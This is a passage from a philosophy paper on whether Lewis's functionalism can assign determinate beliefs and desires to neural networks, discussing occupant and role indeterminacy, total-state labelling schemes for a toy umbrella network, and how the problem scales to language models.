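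Méloux and colleagues also discuss a dispute about whether experiments on a model's activations can mislead us. One group warned that an intervention may work by activating a dormant pathway, which would give a false picture of the model's normal mechanism. Another group replied that the explanation still lets us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goals of an explanation resolves the dispute. This is reasonable if the goal is control, but an ascription of belief or desire is also supposed to be true. A pluralist about d and d′ would have to say that, on a dry day, the network wants to stay dry relative to one explanatory purpose but not relative to another.

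She could instead deny that there is any further fact. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Few people think that a planet must really obey one and not the other. They also suggest that people expect a single explanation partly because they dislike unresolved questions. That may be true, but Lewis requires a unique realizer because his definitions use the phrase "the occupant". A pluralist who gives up that phrase also gives up Lewis's way of identifying a belief with a particular state.

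### Labelling total states

All these responses assume that beliefs and desires are separate states. Lewis doubted that commonsense psychology is committed to this. Suppose the mind represents the world the way a map does. No piece of a map of Melbourne shows only that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, because any piece that shows this also shows that the two suburbs are adjacent and that a street runs along the border. If beliefs are like that, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the blues. "He turned left because he believes that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" would then mean that he turned left because he has a system of beliefs according to which, among other things, Collingwood is east of Fitzroy.

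Elliott quotes a 1986 letter in which Lewis advises functionalists like himself to "use fairly total states", at least for belief. The umbrella network has four total states, one for each row of the table. Since we can calculate d′ from b and d, and d from b and d′, both pairs describe the same four states. In the deeper network, the total state includes both b and b2. If we use total states, we no longer have to decide which state is the desire.

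The remaining choice is between labels. Lewis treated contents as labels for states, like numbers for temperatures. The two pairs give the same labels to the total states that occur in rain, but swap the labels of the other two states. The state produced by the instruction alone therefore means "no rain, and I want to stay dry" under one pair and "no rain, and I don't mind" under the other.

This helps because Lewis's principles of fit apply to labels. In his model, evidence changes a subject's beliefs but not her basic values. On the first scheme, the arrival of rain never changes whether the network wants to stay dry. On the second, it creates that desire if there has been an instruction and removes it if there hasn't. So if wanting to stay dry is a basic value, only the first scheme fits. We also don't have to discover first which internal states are basic desires, because the values are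 part of the label.

An interpreter can save the second scheme by choosing stranger values. With an instruction, the network would want to be dry if and only if it is raining, and without one, it would want to be dry if and only if it is not raining. Rain changes neither value, and together with the network's beliefs they produce the same pattern as d′. To reject these values, we need Lewis's other principles, which count against unreasonable values and gerrymandered contents.

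Appealing to total states therefore replaces what Elliott calls *occupant indeterminacy*, where several states fill one role, with *role indeterminacy*, where several contents suit one state. Lewis offers a solution to the second, a preference for natural contents, but it doesn't help with the first. He had already said in *Putnam's Paradox* that starting with thoughts instead of words would "relocate, rather than avoid" Putnam's problem, and Stalnaker agrees that a version of it remains.

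The choice of labels matters for desires in a way it doesn't for temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, and we could likewise translate between the two schemes for the umbrella network. But we use desire labels to judge whether someone got what she wanted, as well as to track causes. If the courier steals Ann's money, Ann is unlucky on one scheme and lucky on the other, and translating between the schemes doesn't remove that disagreement.

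Total states also make it easier for a system to qualify as having beliefs. One of the umbrella networks has a single working unit, which comes on only when there is rain and an instruction. This network fails by itself, because the same total state occurs with rain alone and with neither input, and that state can't mean both that it is raining and that it isn't. Adding the idle unit that gives each input a number produces four total states, which we can label exactly as we labelled those of the original network. These states respond to evidence correctly and produce the right behaviour, although only the idle unit, which affects nothing, records rain alone. Requiring a belief to have its own effects would exclude this network, at least until someone built a look-up table for it. Elliott makes a related point about Putnam's argument that almost anything runs almost any program. The argument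 worked against early functionalism partly because it matched total mental states to total physical states, and it seems to fail once mental states have causal roles within the system.

A language model has far more than four total states, and almost every prompt produces a new one. Nobody can label them one at a time, so we need what Lewis called a scheme, a rule that assigns attitudes to a subject based on its total physical state. Two schemes can agree on every prompt tried so far and disagree on the next. They can also differ on a single prompt, as the groupings of the mice did, and both fit well enough. Natural contents do not settle which scheme to prefer, because both may use the label "it is raining" and disagree only about which total states should have it. To choose between them, we would again need a reason to regard some groups of activations as more natural than others.
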